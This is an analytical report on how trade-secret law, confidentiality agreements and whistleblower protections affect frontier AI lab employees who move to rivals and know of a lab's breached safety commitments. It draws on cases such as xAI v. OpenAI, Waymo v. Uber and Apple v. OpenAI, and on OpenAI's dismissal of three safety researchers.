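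Labs shouldn't rely too heavily on either of Lin's rulings. They come from one trial judge, don't bind other courts and concern only what xAI alleged in its complaints. Nobody has tested the evidence at trial. xAI also gave notice in July 2026 that it would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

On appeal, the Ninth Circuit may look closely at the distinction between acquiring and receiving. In *JustMed v. Byce* (2010), a case about Idaho's trade-secret act, it used a dictionary definition of "acquire" that includes coming into possession of something. Lin thought the definition left the question open. Even if the Ninth Circuit disagrees with her, xAI would still have to overturn her finding about what OpenAI knew.

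On the day xAI filed its notice of appeal, OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal fees, arguing that xAI had sued in bad faith. Such awards are rare. Most courts require both a claim with no reasonable basis and an improper motive, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary on the case by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no ruling on either the appeal or the fee request. If OpenAI wins its fees, labs may be more reluctant to sue a rival for hiring someone who knows their safety practices.

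### The order against Xuechen Li

xAI did better against Li himself. On 28 August 2025, about a month before it sued OpenAI, it accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, violating California's computer-access law and committing fraud, in xAI's *Complaint* (2025). It said that he had taken its secrets in July after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling $7 million of xAI shares, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI*.

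Five days later, Lin, who was also the judge in this case, granted a temporary restraining order. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days so that specialists could find and delete xAI's files. He could not work on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or communicate about generative AI with any of their employees, suppliers or customers, until xAI confirmed that its confidential information was gone.

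The ban on communication covered much more than the secrets it was meant to protect. If Li had known that xAI had skipped a safety test, he could not have told OpenAI, because that would have been a remark about generative AI. It was also up to xAI to confirm that the files were gone. If a witness to a breach also copies a lab's files, the lab can seek a similar order, which would keep the witness quiet about the breach as well.

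The order was short-term, however, and rested on evidence that Li had taken files. It was due to expire on 7 October 2025 unless the court extended it, and Beck Reed Riden reported that a hearing on a longer injunction had moved to 2 December. By then federal prosecutors were also investigating Li. When xAI's lawyers asked whether he had shared its secrets with OpenAI, he declined to answer, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Lin noted that refusal in her June 2026 ruling but said it couldn't show what OpenAI knew. There appears to be no public report of a trial or settlement in Li's case.

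OpenAI withdrew its job offer, so Li never started work there. This protected xAI's code but, as Beck Reed Riden pointed out, it weakened xAI's case against OpenAI, because xAI could hardly claim that Li had used the code at OpenAI.

### Staff who know too much

In some states, a company can ask a court to delay a former employee's new job without showing that the employee took or revealed anything. Under the inevitable disclosure doctrine, the company argues that someone who does nearly the same job for a competitor can't help using what they know.

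The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California and knew its plans for pricing and marketing sports drinks. He left for Quaker Oats, which made the competing drink Gatorade. A federal appeals court in Chicago, applying Illinois law, upheld an order that kept him out of his new job for about six months. The judges compared PepsiCo to a team whose player had left, playbook in hand, to join the other side before a big game. They also doubted Redmond's honesty, because he had misled PepsiCo about the job offer.

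Under that approach, Lab B could ask a court to keep its head of testing away from Lab A for several months simply because that person knows Lab B's test results and plans. Any news of the skipped test would then reach Lab A as late as it does after a long garden leave.

California courts reject the doctrine. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), the lock maker Schlage tried to stop its former vice-president of sales from working for a rival, Kwikset. The state appeals court refused, reasoning that the doctrine would turn a confidentiality agreement into a non-compete, which California doesn't allow. OpenAI relied on a similar principle when it told Lin that "mere access is not misuse".

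The Defend Trade Secrets Act limits the doctrine too. A federal court can use the Act to restrict someone's new job only if there is evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely because of what the person knows. It also can't stop the person from taking the job or override a state law that protects the freedom to work. Someone who leaves Lab B with only memories can therefore start at a Californian rival the next day, but still can't reveal trade secrets there.

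### Three remarks at Lab A

Suppose one of the 200 people who know about Lab B's skipped test joins Lab A in San Francisco. The legal risk to the recruit and Lab A depends on what the recruit says and how they say it.

The recruit might say only, "They skipped the test." This probably isn't a trade secret, because it gives Lab A no technical or commercial method. If that's right, Lab A may ask about it, repeat it and act on it without breaking trade-secret law, though the recruit may still be breaking a contract. The risk rises with each added detail. It is still fairly safe to say, "They gave the model to staff on 3 June and started testing on 10 June," but "They skipped it because it gives the wrong answer on models trained with their new method" begins to reveal what Lab B learned from its research.

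Now suppose the recruit tells Lab A, "Here is the test result, and here is how they trained the model." A training method that rivals don't know is a typical trade secret. The test result may also be one if the model is unreleased, since it shows how capable Lab B's next product is. The recruit would probably be liable just for telling Lab A, because they learned both under a duty of secrecy.

Lab A's liability would depend on what it knew and did. If its engineers heard a detailed recipe from someone who had just left Lab B, they would find it harder than Li's interviewers to say they didn't recognise a secret. On Lin's reading of the Act, Lab A would still not be liable for hearing the recipe unprompted, but it would be liable for using it or passing it to another company.

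Lab B might struggle to prove that Lab A had used the recipe. Lawyers can compare two programs line by line, but Beck Reed Riden argued that it may be nearly impossible to trace a stolen method through the training of a large model without access to the defendant's systems. Courts sometimes infer use from timing instead. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a start-up demonstrated advanced self-driving features ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day at WeRide. WeRide's expert said that nobody could have developed them independently in that time, which helped WeRide win an injunction. If Lab A heard Lab B's recipe in May and released a much better model in August, it might have to defend itself even if the work was entirely its own.

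Third, the recruit might bring a copy of Lab B's test log, marked "Lab B: confidential, internal use only". This is the best evidence of the breach and the most dangerous to accept. The label removes nearly all the doubts that helped OpenAI and makes the case look much more like *Genentech*. If Lab A had asked for the log, it would have induced the recruit to break a duty of secrecy, which the Act lists as an improper means. If the log arrived unasked, Lab A could claim to have received it passively, but that claim would be harder to believe once its staff had read and copied the log.

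The skipped test itself is probably not a secret, but that wouldn't help much, because a real test log would also contain the questions, scores and model settings, and some of those probably would be secret. Lab B could also seek an order like the one against Li, which would let specialists search the recruit's devices and might keep the recruit from talking to Lab A at all.

Lab A's lawyers would almost certainly tell it to send the log back, which would leave it with only the recruit's word.

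### Who may safely receive a secret

A mover who wants to report a breach with evidence has a safer route. Section 1833(b), part of the Defend Trade Secrets Act, protects individuals from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may disclose it to an attorney or, directly or indirectly, to a federal, state or local official. They may also include it in a court filing made under seal.

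Employers must mention this immunity in any contract with an employee that covers trade secrets or other confidential information. An employer that leaves it out can't recover the extra damages for wilful misappropriation, or its legal fees, from that employee.

The immunity does not cover disclosures to a rival lab. An official who receives a secret in confidence can investigate without using it to compete with the owner, so the secret keeps most of its value. A competitor is the recipient most able to destroy that value. The immunity also protects only the individual who makes the disclosure, so Lab A could not rely on it even if the recruit could.

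A recruit might try to get round this by arguing that a confidential conversation with Lab A's own lawyer was covered, since the section refers to "an attorney" without saying whose. Relying on that argument would be risky. The recruit would have to show that the conversation's only purpose was to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, even though the lawyer works for a company that stands to gain from the information.

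In many cases there would also be no violation of law to report, because Lab B's promise was voluntary. There might be one if Lab B had told customers or investors that the test took place, since that could be fraud or deceptive advertising. But a recruit who knows only that the test came a week late may not know what Lab B told customers or investors. Without good reason to suspect a violation, the recruit could not count on the immunity even if they took the log to a government official.

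## Do confidentiality contracts and whistleblower laws leave room to tell a rival?

A recruit who tells Lab A that their former employer, Lab B, skipped a test probably doesn't violate trade-secret law but probably does breach their old contract. Frontier labs have new staff sign a confidentiality agreement, in which they promise not to disclose the employer's non-public information, and it usually still binds them after they leave. Whistleblower laws can override such an agreement, but only when the person reports to a recipient the law names.

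### What the contract covers

A confidentiality agreement can cover much more than trade secrets, and often covers everything staff learn at work that the company hasn't published. Lab B could therefore sue a former employee for repeating even the date it began testing a model. Some companies write very broad agreements to be safe, without meaning to silence whistleblowers, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*.

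If a former employee breaks the agreement, a Californian lab can claim the resulting losses. Suppose a remark by a recruit from Lab B leads Lab A to drop a planned delay, and Lab B then loses customers. Lab B would have to prove that the remark caused the loss and show how much it lost. It would also be asking a judge to compensate it for an advantage it gained by breaking its own promise. It could not claim punitive damages, which California does not allow for breach of contract. It could ask for an order against further disclosures, and for its legal fees if the contract provides for them.

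The sum at stake may therefore be small, but the engineer would have to pay lawyers to fight a much richer opponent.

Lab A isn't a party to the recruit's contract with Lab B, but Lab B could accuse it of inducing the recruit to break it. Lab A could hardly say it didn't know about the contract, since its own staff sign similar ones. In California the claim might fail, because the state's trade-secret act displaces many related claims, though judges disagree about how far it displaces claims over information that isn't a trade secret. Lab A is safer if the recruit volunteers the information than if a manager asks for it.

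### When a court will not enforce it

American courts generally enforce contracts, but they can refuse to enforce a term that conflicts with an important public policy. LawAI notes that courts have sometimes done this for genuine whistleblowers. But an employee can't be sure in advance that a court will do so, and the threat of a lawsuit may keep them quiet.

In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), a firm that surveyed oil wells had promised to keep a client's results confidential. It found that the client's well ran under neighbouring land, and told the neighbour. The client sued for breach of contract and lost, because a federal appeals court would not enforce a promise to conceal what might be a crime.

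Like Lab A, the neighbour was a private party, but it was also the apparent victim of the crime. Lab A may have lost something by trusting Lab B, but breaking a voluntary promise is usually not a crime. A recruit would have to argue that public safety matters more than the contract, which is harder when the disclosure is to a competitor that might respond by dropping its own safety tests.

Whistleblowers can also lose this protection by taking too much. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), a defence contractor's employee copied almost 11 gigabytes of company files, which she said she needed to expose fraud. The Ninth Circuit upheld the company's claim for breach of her confidentiality agreement because she had copied files so indiscriminately. A recruit who took Lab B's whole test archive could lose for the same reason, even if one page of it proved that Lab B had broken a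 safety commitment.

California courts will also strike down a confidentiality agreement that works as a non-compete. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a state appeals court voided terms so broad that they would have kept a former employee from working in securities trading at all. The ruling would do less for an engineer who wanted to describe Lab B's testing than for one whom Lab B tried to keep out of AI, because people can keep quiet about a skipped test and still do their jobs.

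### The exit agreements at OpenAI

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The promise lasted for life and, as LawAI points out, covered even criticism based on publicly known facts. Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

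After the news site Vox published the terms, OpenAI apologised and said it would remove them from its exit papers. It also released most former employees from promises they had already made.

In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They wanted the labs to stop using non-disparagement agreements and to let staff take concerns to board members, regulators and watchdog groups. TIME reported that they also wanted staff to be able to go public without retaliation if those channels failed. The signatories did not ask for a right to tell competitors.

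The letter said little about what any lab had done wrong. Platformer suggested this might be because the signatories could not reveal more without breaking their confidentiality agreements.

Two labs have since made public promises about such terms. OpenAI published a policy in October 2024 on how staff can raise concerns. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its exit agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and told the people who had signed them that they were free to raise safety concerns. In the October 2024 version of its safety framework, it promised not to use such terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear to have published much less about their exit terms.

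None of this released anyone from a confidentiality agreement. A former OpenAI or Anthropic employee can now call the company careless with little risk of losing their shares. They still can't safely say that it started testing a model on 10 June, though Lab A would learn far more from that date than from the criticism.

### To whom may staff speak?

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people for certain reports, and some also prevent employers from using contracts to block those reports. The table compares four rules now in force with the main federal bill. None of them protects someone who privately tells a competitor.

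| Law | What the report must concern | Who may receive it | Does it cover former employees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | It doesn't mention them |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | A suspected violation of any law or regulation | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem | Partly |
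| SEC Rule 21F-17 | A possible violation of securities law | Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Yes |
| EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | A breach of the AI Act | The company's own channel, national authorities, the EU's AI Office, and in some cases the public | Yes |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | A violation of law, a security weakness, or a "substantial and specific" danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors | Yes |

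SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects a warning about a danger only if the danger could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Few people who know about a skipped test could show that it created such a danger. But the act also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If Lab B commits in its framework to testing every model before its own staff use it, skipping the test may be illegal, and a witness can report it without having to show a catastrophic danger.

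The act's whistleblower rules cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Of the 200 people who know about the skipped test, the rules would cover the testers and perhaps the managers who approved early access. They probably would not cover an engineer who only used the new model to write code.

That engineer could still rely on section 1102.5, which covers employees throughout California. LawAI calls it the most important existing protection for staff at frontier labs. It applies only when the employee has reasonable cause to believe that somebody broke a law or regulation, so it covers a skipped test only if SB 53 or another law required the test. An exception also lets employers act against staff who reveal trade secrets. An employee who needs to include a trade secret in a report would depend on the federal immunity for confidential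 reports to officials and lawyers.

Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding a person who wants to contact the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. It applies to both private and listed companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for exit agreements that made departing staff give up any whistleblower award. In 2024, lawyers for OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke its rules, according to LawAI. But the rule would help someone who knew about Lab B's skipped test only if the breach might also involve securities fraud, for instance because Lab B had told investors that it tests every model. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that staff of publicly traded companies may also be protected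 under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act when they report securities fraud.

The EU gives former employees the clearest protection. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including former employees. They are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened a confidential online channel for reports in November 2025.

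The directive also protects people who go public if official reports have led to no action or the danger is imminent. Lab A could read such a public statement, but a private conversation with its managers would not count as going public. An engineer in San Francisco also could not rely on a Californian court to apply the European protections.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026). That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August, Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. There appears to be no public report since then that either version has become law.

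The bill would cover serious dangers that break no law, and no contract could waive its protections. According to CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, it would protect reports to supervisors, Congress, and most federal regulatory and law enforcement agencies. It would not protect disclosures to journalists or watchdog groups. Bullock and Arnold (2025) approved of limits like these in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, because a broader law might let disgruntled staff give technical secrets to competitors. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the bill to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious, but that change would still not protect staff who privately tell a rival.

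### Reporting Lab B after joining Lab A

A person who moves to a rival keeps the right to report the old employer to an authority. Suppose a tester leaves Lab B for Lab A and only later realises that the skipped test broke Lab B's published framework. The tester could consult a lawyer and then give California's attorney general the dates and model names. The federal immunity would cover any trade secrets in such a confidential report.

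It is less clear whether California's own whistleblower laws would protect the tester, because they mainly concern what employers do to current staff. But Lab B can no longer fire the tester, which removes one of the main reasons to stay silent. Section 1102.5 also forbids Lab A, as the new employer, to punish the tester for any protected report they made while working at Lab B.

This route gets the news to an official who can investigate, but Lab A may never hear it. The attorney general may take months to decide whether to act, and may not act at all. From 2027, SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish a yearly summary of staff reports, but the information in it must be anonymized and combined. Lab A might read that someone had reported a developer for breaking its framework without learning that the developer was Lab B.

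### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over how they had handled information. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

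OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

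The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak had tried to follow the policies in place at the time.

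Wang's case concerned an executive's email account. The letter says she was given access for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. The three also denied leaking information to a news site about a new OpenAI model whose reasoning might be harder to monitor.

Balesni came closest to sharing information with a rival. He was helping several companies develop commitments to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring, which involved communicating a lot with people outside OpenAI. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about his work, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He said he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

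If the researchers' account is right, even staff whose job is to talk to outsiders can lose that job when the rules are unclear. An engineer without permission to talk to outsiders would have more reason to keep quiet, even after moving to another lab. If this caution made recruits half as likely to say something usable, Lab A's chance of hearing about the skipped test within a year would fall from 70 to 45 per cent.

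The public evidence doesn't show whose account is right, because OpenAI has not published its findings and the researchers may not know everything the company had against them. Both could be partly right if the researchers broke a written rule that managers had not previously enforced. The case also involved current employees at one lab, whereas a lab can sue someone who has left for a rival but can't dismiss them. Nobody has measured whether OpenAI's staff became more cautious afterwards, although the researchers said their former colleagues were afraid to speak.

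### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Labs have good reasons to keep much of their work confidential. LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's models and methods by hiring someone with access to them. Labs would then have less reason to invest in research. Disclosure could also be dangerous, since details of how a model helps with biological weapons might help someone reproduce that ability, and a description of weak security could help a thief.

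These reasons apply much less to the bare fact that Lab B skipped a test it had publicly promised to run. Lab B made that promise so that others would rely on it, and it has no obvious legitimate interest in hiding the breach from them. Balesni's practice of removing sensitive details, if the letter describes it accurately, suggests that staff can sometimes discuss safety commitments with outsiders without revealing the technology.

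Reporting to officials instead of rivals is a reasonable compromise when a breach is illegal. But many shared commitments are not required by law, and officials may have no power to enforce them.

Lab B's hidden training run may break no law if the three-month pause exists only as an agreement between the labs, and Lab B has not misled its investors or broken its published framework. Section 1102.5 and Rule 21F-17 might then not apply to the ten people who know about the run, and SB 53 might help them only if the run poses a catastrophic danger. Their confidentiality agreements would still forbid them to tell Lab A, which is holding back its own training because it believes Lab B is doing the same.

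## When does learning from new hires become espionage, and can it speed up the race?

Before the three-month pause ends, Lab A is unlikely to hire any of the ten people who know about Lab B's hidden training run. If Lab A's managers suspect a run, they may go looking for proof. They could question recruits from Lab B, hire somebody from Lab B's training team, or find an employee willing to pass on news while still working there. An employee still at Lab B could tell them about the run the day it started. Lab A therefore has the most reason to spy when the breach is the kind that would hurt it most.

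### From listening to spying

The legal risk depends on how Lab A gets the information and whether the information is a trade secret. The table gives the likely position in California.

| What Lab A does | If it learns only that Lab B skipped a test | If it learns how Lab B trains its models |
|---|---|---|
| Hears what a recruit volunteers | Probably lawful for Lab A, though the recruit may breach a contract | Possibly lawful to hear, but unlawful to use |
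| Asks pointed questions | Lab B could accuse it of inducing a breach of contract | Probably misappropriation if the recruit answers |
| Hires someone for what they know | Lawful | Lawful to hire for skill, but risky if the aim is to get secrets |
| Asks for documents or objects | Risky, because test records usually contain know-how too | Misappropriation, and a crime if Lab A acts knowingly |
| Keeps a source inside Lab B | The source breaks a duty of loyalty, and payment may be bribery | Probably a criminal conspiracy |

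Employers routinely ask about past work, and the judge in xAI's case against OpenAI saw nothing wrong with that. A question becomes pointed when only an insider could answer it. An employer can ask a pointed question without asking for any technology, such as "Did staff get the model before testing started?", but "What data did they add in the last month of training?" is a request for technology.

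Hiring people for their skill is hard to separate from hiring them for their secrets, because employers pay for knowledge in both cases. Lab A may hire Lab B's head of testing because that person designs good tests. Lab A has a weaker defence against a charge of espionage if it offers an unusually large bonus, asks only about Lab B's unreleased model, and has no work for the person afterwards.

A source who still works at Lab B owes it loyalty. California's Penal Code makes it a crime to bribe employees to use their position against their employer's interests. If Lab A's staff log in to Lab B's systems with the source's account, they may also break computer-crime law.

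### What makes it a crime

Section 1832 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a federal crime to steal a trade secret, copy or pass one on without permission, or receive one knowing it was stolen. Prosecutors have to prove more than a company does in a civil lawsuit. They must show that the defendant acted knowingly, intended the secret to bring economic benefit to someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. If a manager at Lab A merely had reason to know that a recruit was revealing secrets, the lab could face a civil claim, but the manager would not be guilty of this crime.

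An individual can go to prison for up to ten years. A company can be fined $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater. The section also covers attempts and conspiracies, so a manager who arranges for a recruit to bring Lab B's training code could be guilty even if the recruit never delivers it.

Section 1831, on economic espionage, applies when the defendant intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent working for one. The benefit need not be economic. The maximum penalties rise to 15 years in prison and, for a company, a fine of $10 million or three times the secret's value.

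Neither section covers facts that aren't trade secrets, so a recruit who tells Lab A only that Lab B skipped a test almost certainly commits no crime under them. Whether it is a crime to reveal the hidden training run is less clear, because the run's existence might be a trade secret.

### Waymo v. Uber

Waymo's lawsuit against Uber is the best-known case in which a hire led to both a settlement and a conviction. Anthony Levandowski was an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. In December 2015 he downloaded about 14,000 of the project's files. He resigned the next month and founded Otto, a self-driving truck company, which Uber agreed to buy in 2016. Investigators who checked Otto's staff as part of the deal found that Levandowski had kept Google files, but Uber completed the purchase anyway.

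Waymo became suspicious when a supplier accidentally copied it on an email containing a drawing of an Uber circuit board that looked like one of its own. Waymo sued in February 2017. Uber denied using Waymo's secrets and settled a year later, on the fifth day of the trial, before the jury had to decide whether it had used them. Uber paid $245 million, according to Shultz (2026), in *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets*. The payment was in shares, and Uber also promised to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its vehicles.

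The judge had meanwhile referred the matter to prosecutors, who charged Levandowski, but not Uber, with 33 counts of theft or attempted theft. He pleaded guilty to one and received an 18-month sentence in August 2020. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served it.

The guilty plea concerned a spreadsheet that tracked the project's weekly progress, including its goals and technical problems, but contained no complete design. A log of when Lab B ran its tests, what went wrong and what the team planned next would look rather similar. A recruit who took that log to prove a breach could not safely assume that prosecutors would consider it harmless.

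### Apple's case against OpenAI

The main current case is Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI. It concerns consumer hardware, and the law firm Lowenstein noted that the dispute does not centre on AI models. But it includes detailed allegations about how a frontier lab questions recruits from a competitor.

Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), filed on 10 July in the federal court in San Jose, names as defendants OpenAI, its hardware business io Products, and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. Tan spent 24 years at Apple and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and Liu is an engineer at OpenAI. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple accepts that some of them will inevitably know its secrets.

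Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said that hiring hundreds of a competitor's staff is legal in California. He told Reuters that OpenAI would have a problem if employees had taken confidential documents and OpenAI was using them (*Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026).

Apple's allegations range from pointed questions to a source inside the company. It says Tan used the secret code name of an unannounced product to ask candidates about Apple's plans. He and his colleagues allegedly told candidates who still worked at Apple to bring "actual parts", including batteries and circuit boards, to interviews for "show and tell". OpenAI also allegedly asked for slides, design files and prototypes. Apple says one candidate was surprised that people could take parts out of the office.

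Apple also accuses OpenAI of coaching recruits on how to leave. Tan allegedly warned them not to say where they were going, so that they could stay at Apple for as long as possible. OpenAI allegedly gave them an internal Apple document describing Apple's security checks on departing staff. Someone who has accepted a competitor's offer and still has access to secret projects is well placed to copy files, though people also have innocent reasons to keep a new job quiet.

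The most serious allegations concern Liu, who left Apple on 22 January 2026. Apple says he kept a work laptop, found that a software bug still gave him access to the company's file storage, and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. It also says a colleague still at Apple sent him frequent updates on current projects until she joined OpenAI in April.

Apple based much of this on messages left on its own devices, and it admits it can see almost nothing of what happened inside OpenAI. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* that Apple's allegations against Tan and Liu are highly detailed, while those against OpenAI as a whole are broader.

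### OpenAI's reply and the messages it published

OpenAI denied the allegations on 3 August in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026). It said that it did not have or want Apple's trade secrets, and that Tan had always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information.

It also published messages in which Apple employees asked Liu for help after he had left. In mid-February, one of them asked him to explain a piece of earlier work and suggest an engineer who knew about it. On 5 March, Liu answered another question by naming a team folder and the people to contact. Another person on the thread called the exchange "highly irregular" and asked to leave it.

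These messages support OpenAI's claim that Apple's staff kept treating Liu as a source of information about his old job. They might also explain why he still had some Apple material. But they don't address the dozens of files that Apple says he downloaded.

The companies also disagree about a letter. Apple said that it raised its concerns with OpenAI in February and that OpenAI never responded. OpenAI said that Apple's lawyer emailed the wrong person. The emails OpenAI published don't fully support either account. The lawyer sent his letter to OpenAI's general counsel, as he intended. Minutes later, he sent a misdirected second email that thanked the general counsel for a phone call the lawyer had actually had with a former Apple employee. The general counsel replied to Apple's in-house lawyers that evening, but only to complain about the supposed call.

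### An undertaking and a countersuit

On 13 October Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents quickly and called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. At a hearing the next day he said he was "highly likely" to bar former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information. He was less willing to let Apple inspect every device and file store that might hold its secrets, calling that a "huge ask", according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026).

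OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information. The undertaking, which Davila can enforce, also requires OpenAI to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to MacDailyNews' *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets* (2026), which summarised Bloomberg's reporting. OpenAI did not admit wrongdoing, and no court has found that it took or used Apple's secrets.

On 27 November OpenAI countersued and accused Apple of much the same conduct. It said that a former Apple employee had worked at OpenAI for six months, sent himself dozens of confidential documents about a prototype (in October it had said more than a hundred), and returned to Apple in June. In July he allegedly presented OpenAI's plans to senior Apple staff "at Apple's request", according to the AFP report in Gulf News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over alleged trade secret theft*. OpenAI also suggested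 that he might have joined to steal the documents, Shultz reported.

Apple said in October that it had found no evidence for these claims, and in November it called the countersuit an attempt to distract from its own case. OpenAI also accused Apple of encouraging staff to mix work files with their personal accounts, which it said let Apple accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft (CBS News, *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*, 2026). OpenAI could be right about this even if Apple's claims about Liu are true.

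OpenAI withdrew its motion to dismiss Apple's case on the day it countersued, without giving a reason. The trial is due in July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026). Until then, the case offers little reassurance to a lab that wants a recruit to bring a rival's test log, because Apple obtained an enforceable promise within about three months without having to prove theft at trial. The promise also requires OpenAI to copy 14 employees' devices.

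### Linwei Ding and foreign competitors

Courts treat taking confidential information more severely when a foreign government might benefit. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, uploaded confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described the chips and software that run Google's AI supercomputers. To avoid detection, he copied the material into a note-taking app on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs.

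While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government and wrote that he wanted to help China build computing infrastructure that matched the best in the world. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage under section 1831 and seven counts of trade-secret theft under section 1832.

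Ding's case shows how a prosecutor might view an American engineer who joins a state-backed Chinese lab and tells it about unreleased models, although Ding didn't move between frontier labs and his case had nothing to do with safety commitments. The engineer might describe a dangerous test result only to show that the old employer had ignored its own limits. But if the result was a trade secret, the engineer would have to convince a jury that they had not meant to help a foreign government.

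Chinese law creates a similar risk for people who move the other way. Since 2021, China's criminal code has made supplying trade secrets to foreign organisations a separate offence. A researcher who left Zhipu AI, which signed the Seoul commitments, would therefore have good reason not to tell an American lab how Zhipu had tested its models.

### How a safety question can become cover

Checking a rival's safety commitments can give a lab a respectable reason to ask about the rival's technology. Lab A might ask a recruit whether Lab B tested its latest model before staff used it, then which model that was, how long after training the tests began, and how the model scored on biology. Each question is relevant to whether Lab B kept its promise, but from the answers Lab A also learns that Lab B has an unreleased model, roughly when it finished training, and how good it is at biology.

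The recruit may not notice the change of subject, especially if the questioner works on safety. Even an honest questioner may find it hard to forget the score in a later meeting about Lab A's next model. Lab B knows only that its former tester spent an afternoon describing its tests to a competitor, so it can't tell whether Lab A wanted to check a promise or copy its methods.

A safety motive would not necessarily protect Lab A in court, because trade-secret law is concerned with what the lab acquired and how. Apple's complaint suggests how broadly an owner may define its secrets, listing testing data, performance evaluations, failure analyses and "negative know-how" about approaches Apple had rejected. No court has yet ruled on Apple's list, but Lab B could make a similar list for its own safety tests.

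### How suspicion reduces the number of witnesses

A lab that suspects its rivals of mining recruits for information will probably tell its own staff less. Apple already uses code names, limits project files to people who need them, and restricts which buildings its employees can enter. When its head of smart glasses left for OpenAI in June 2026, Apple had him leave without the usual transition period, according to *OpenAI engineer's 'LOL' moment set stage for legal fight with Apple* (Gurman, 2026).

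The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its internal security after accusing the Chinese lab DeepSeek of copying its models. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues cleared for the project.

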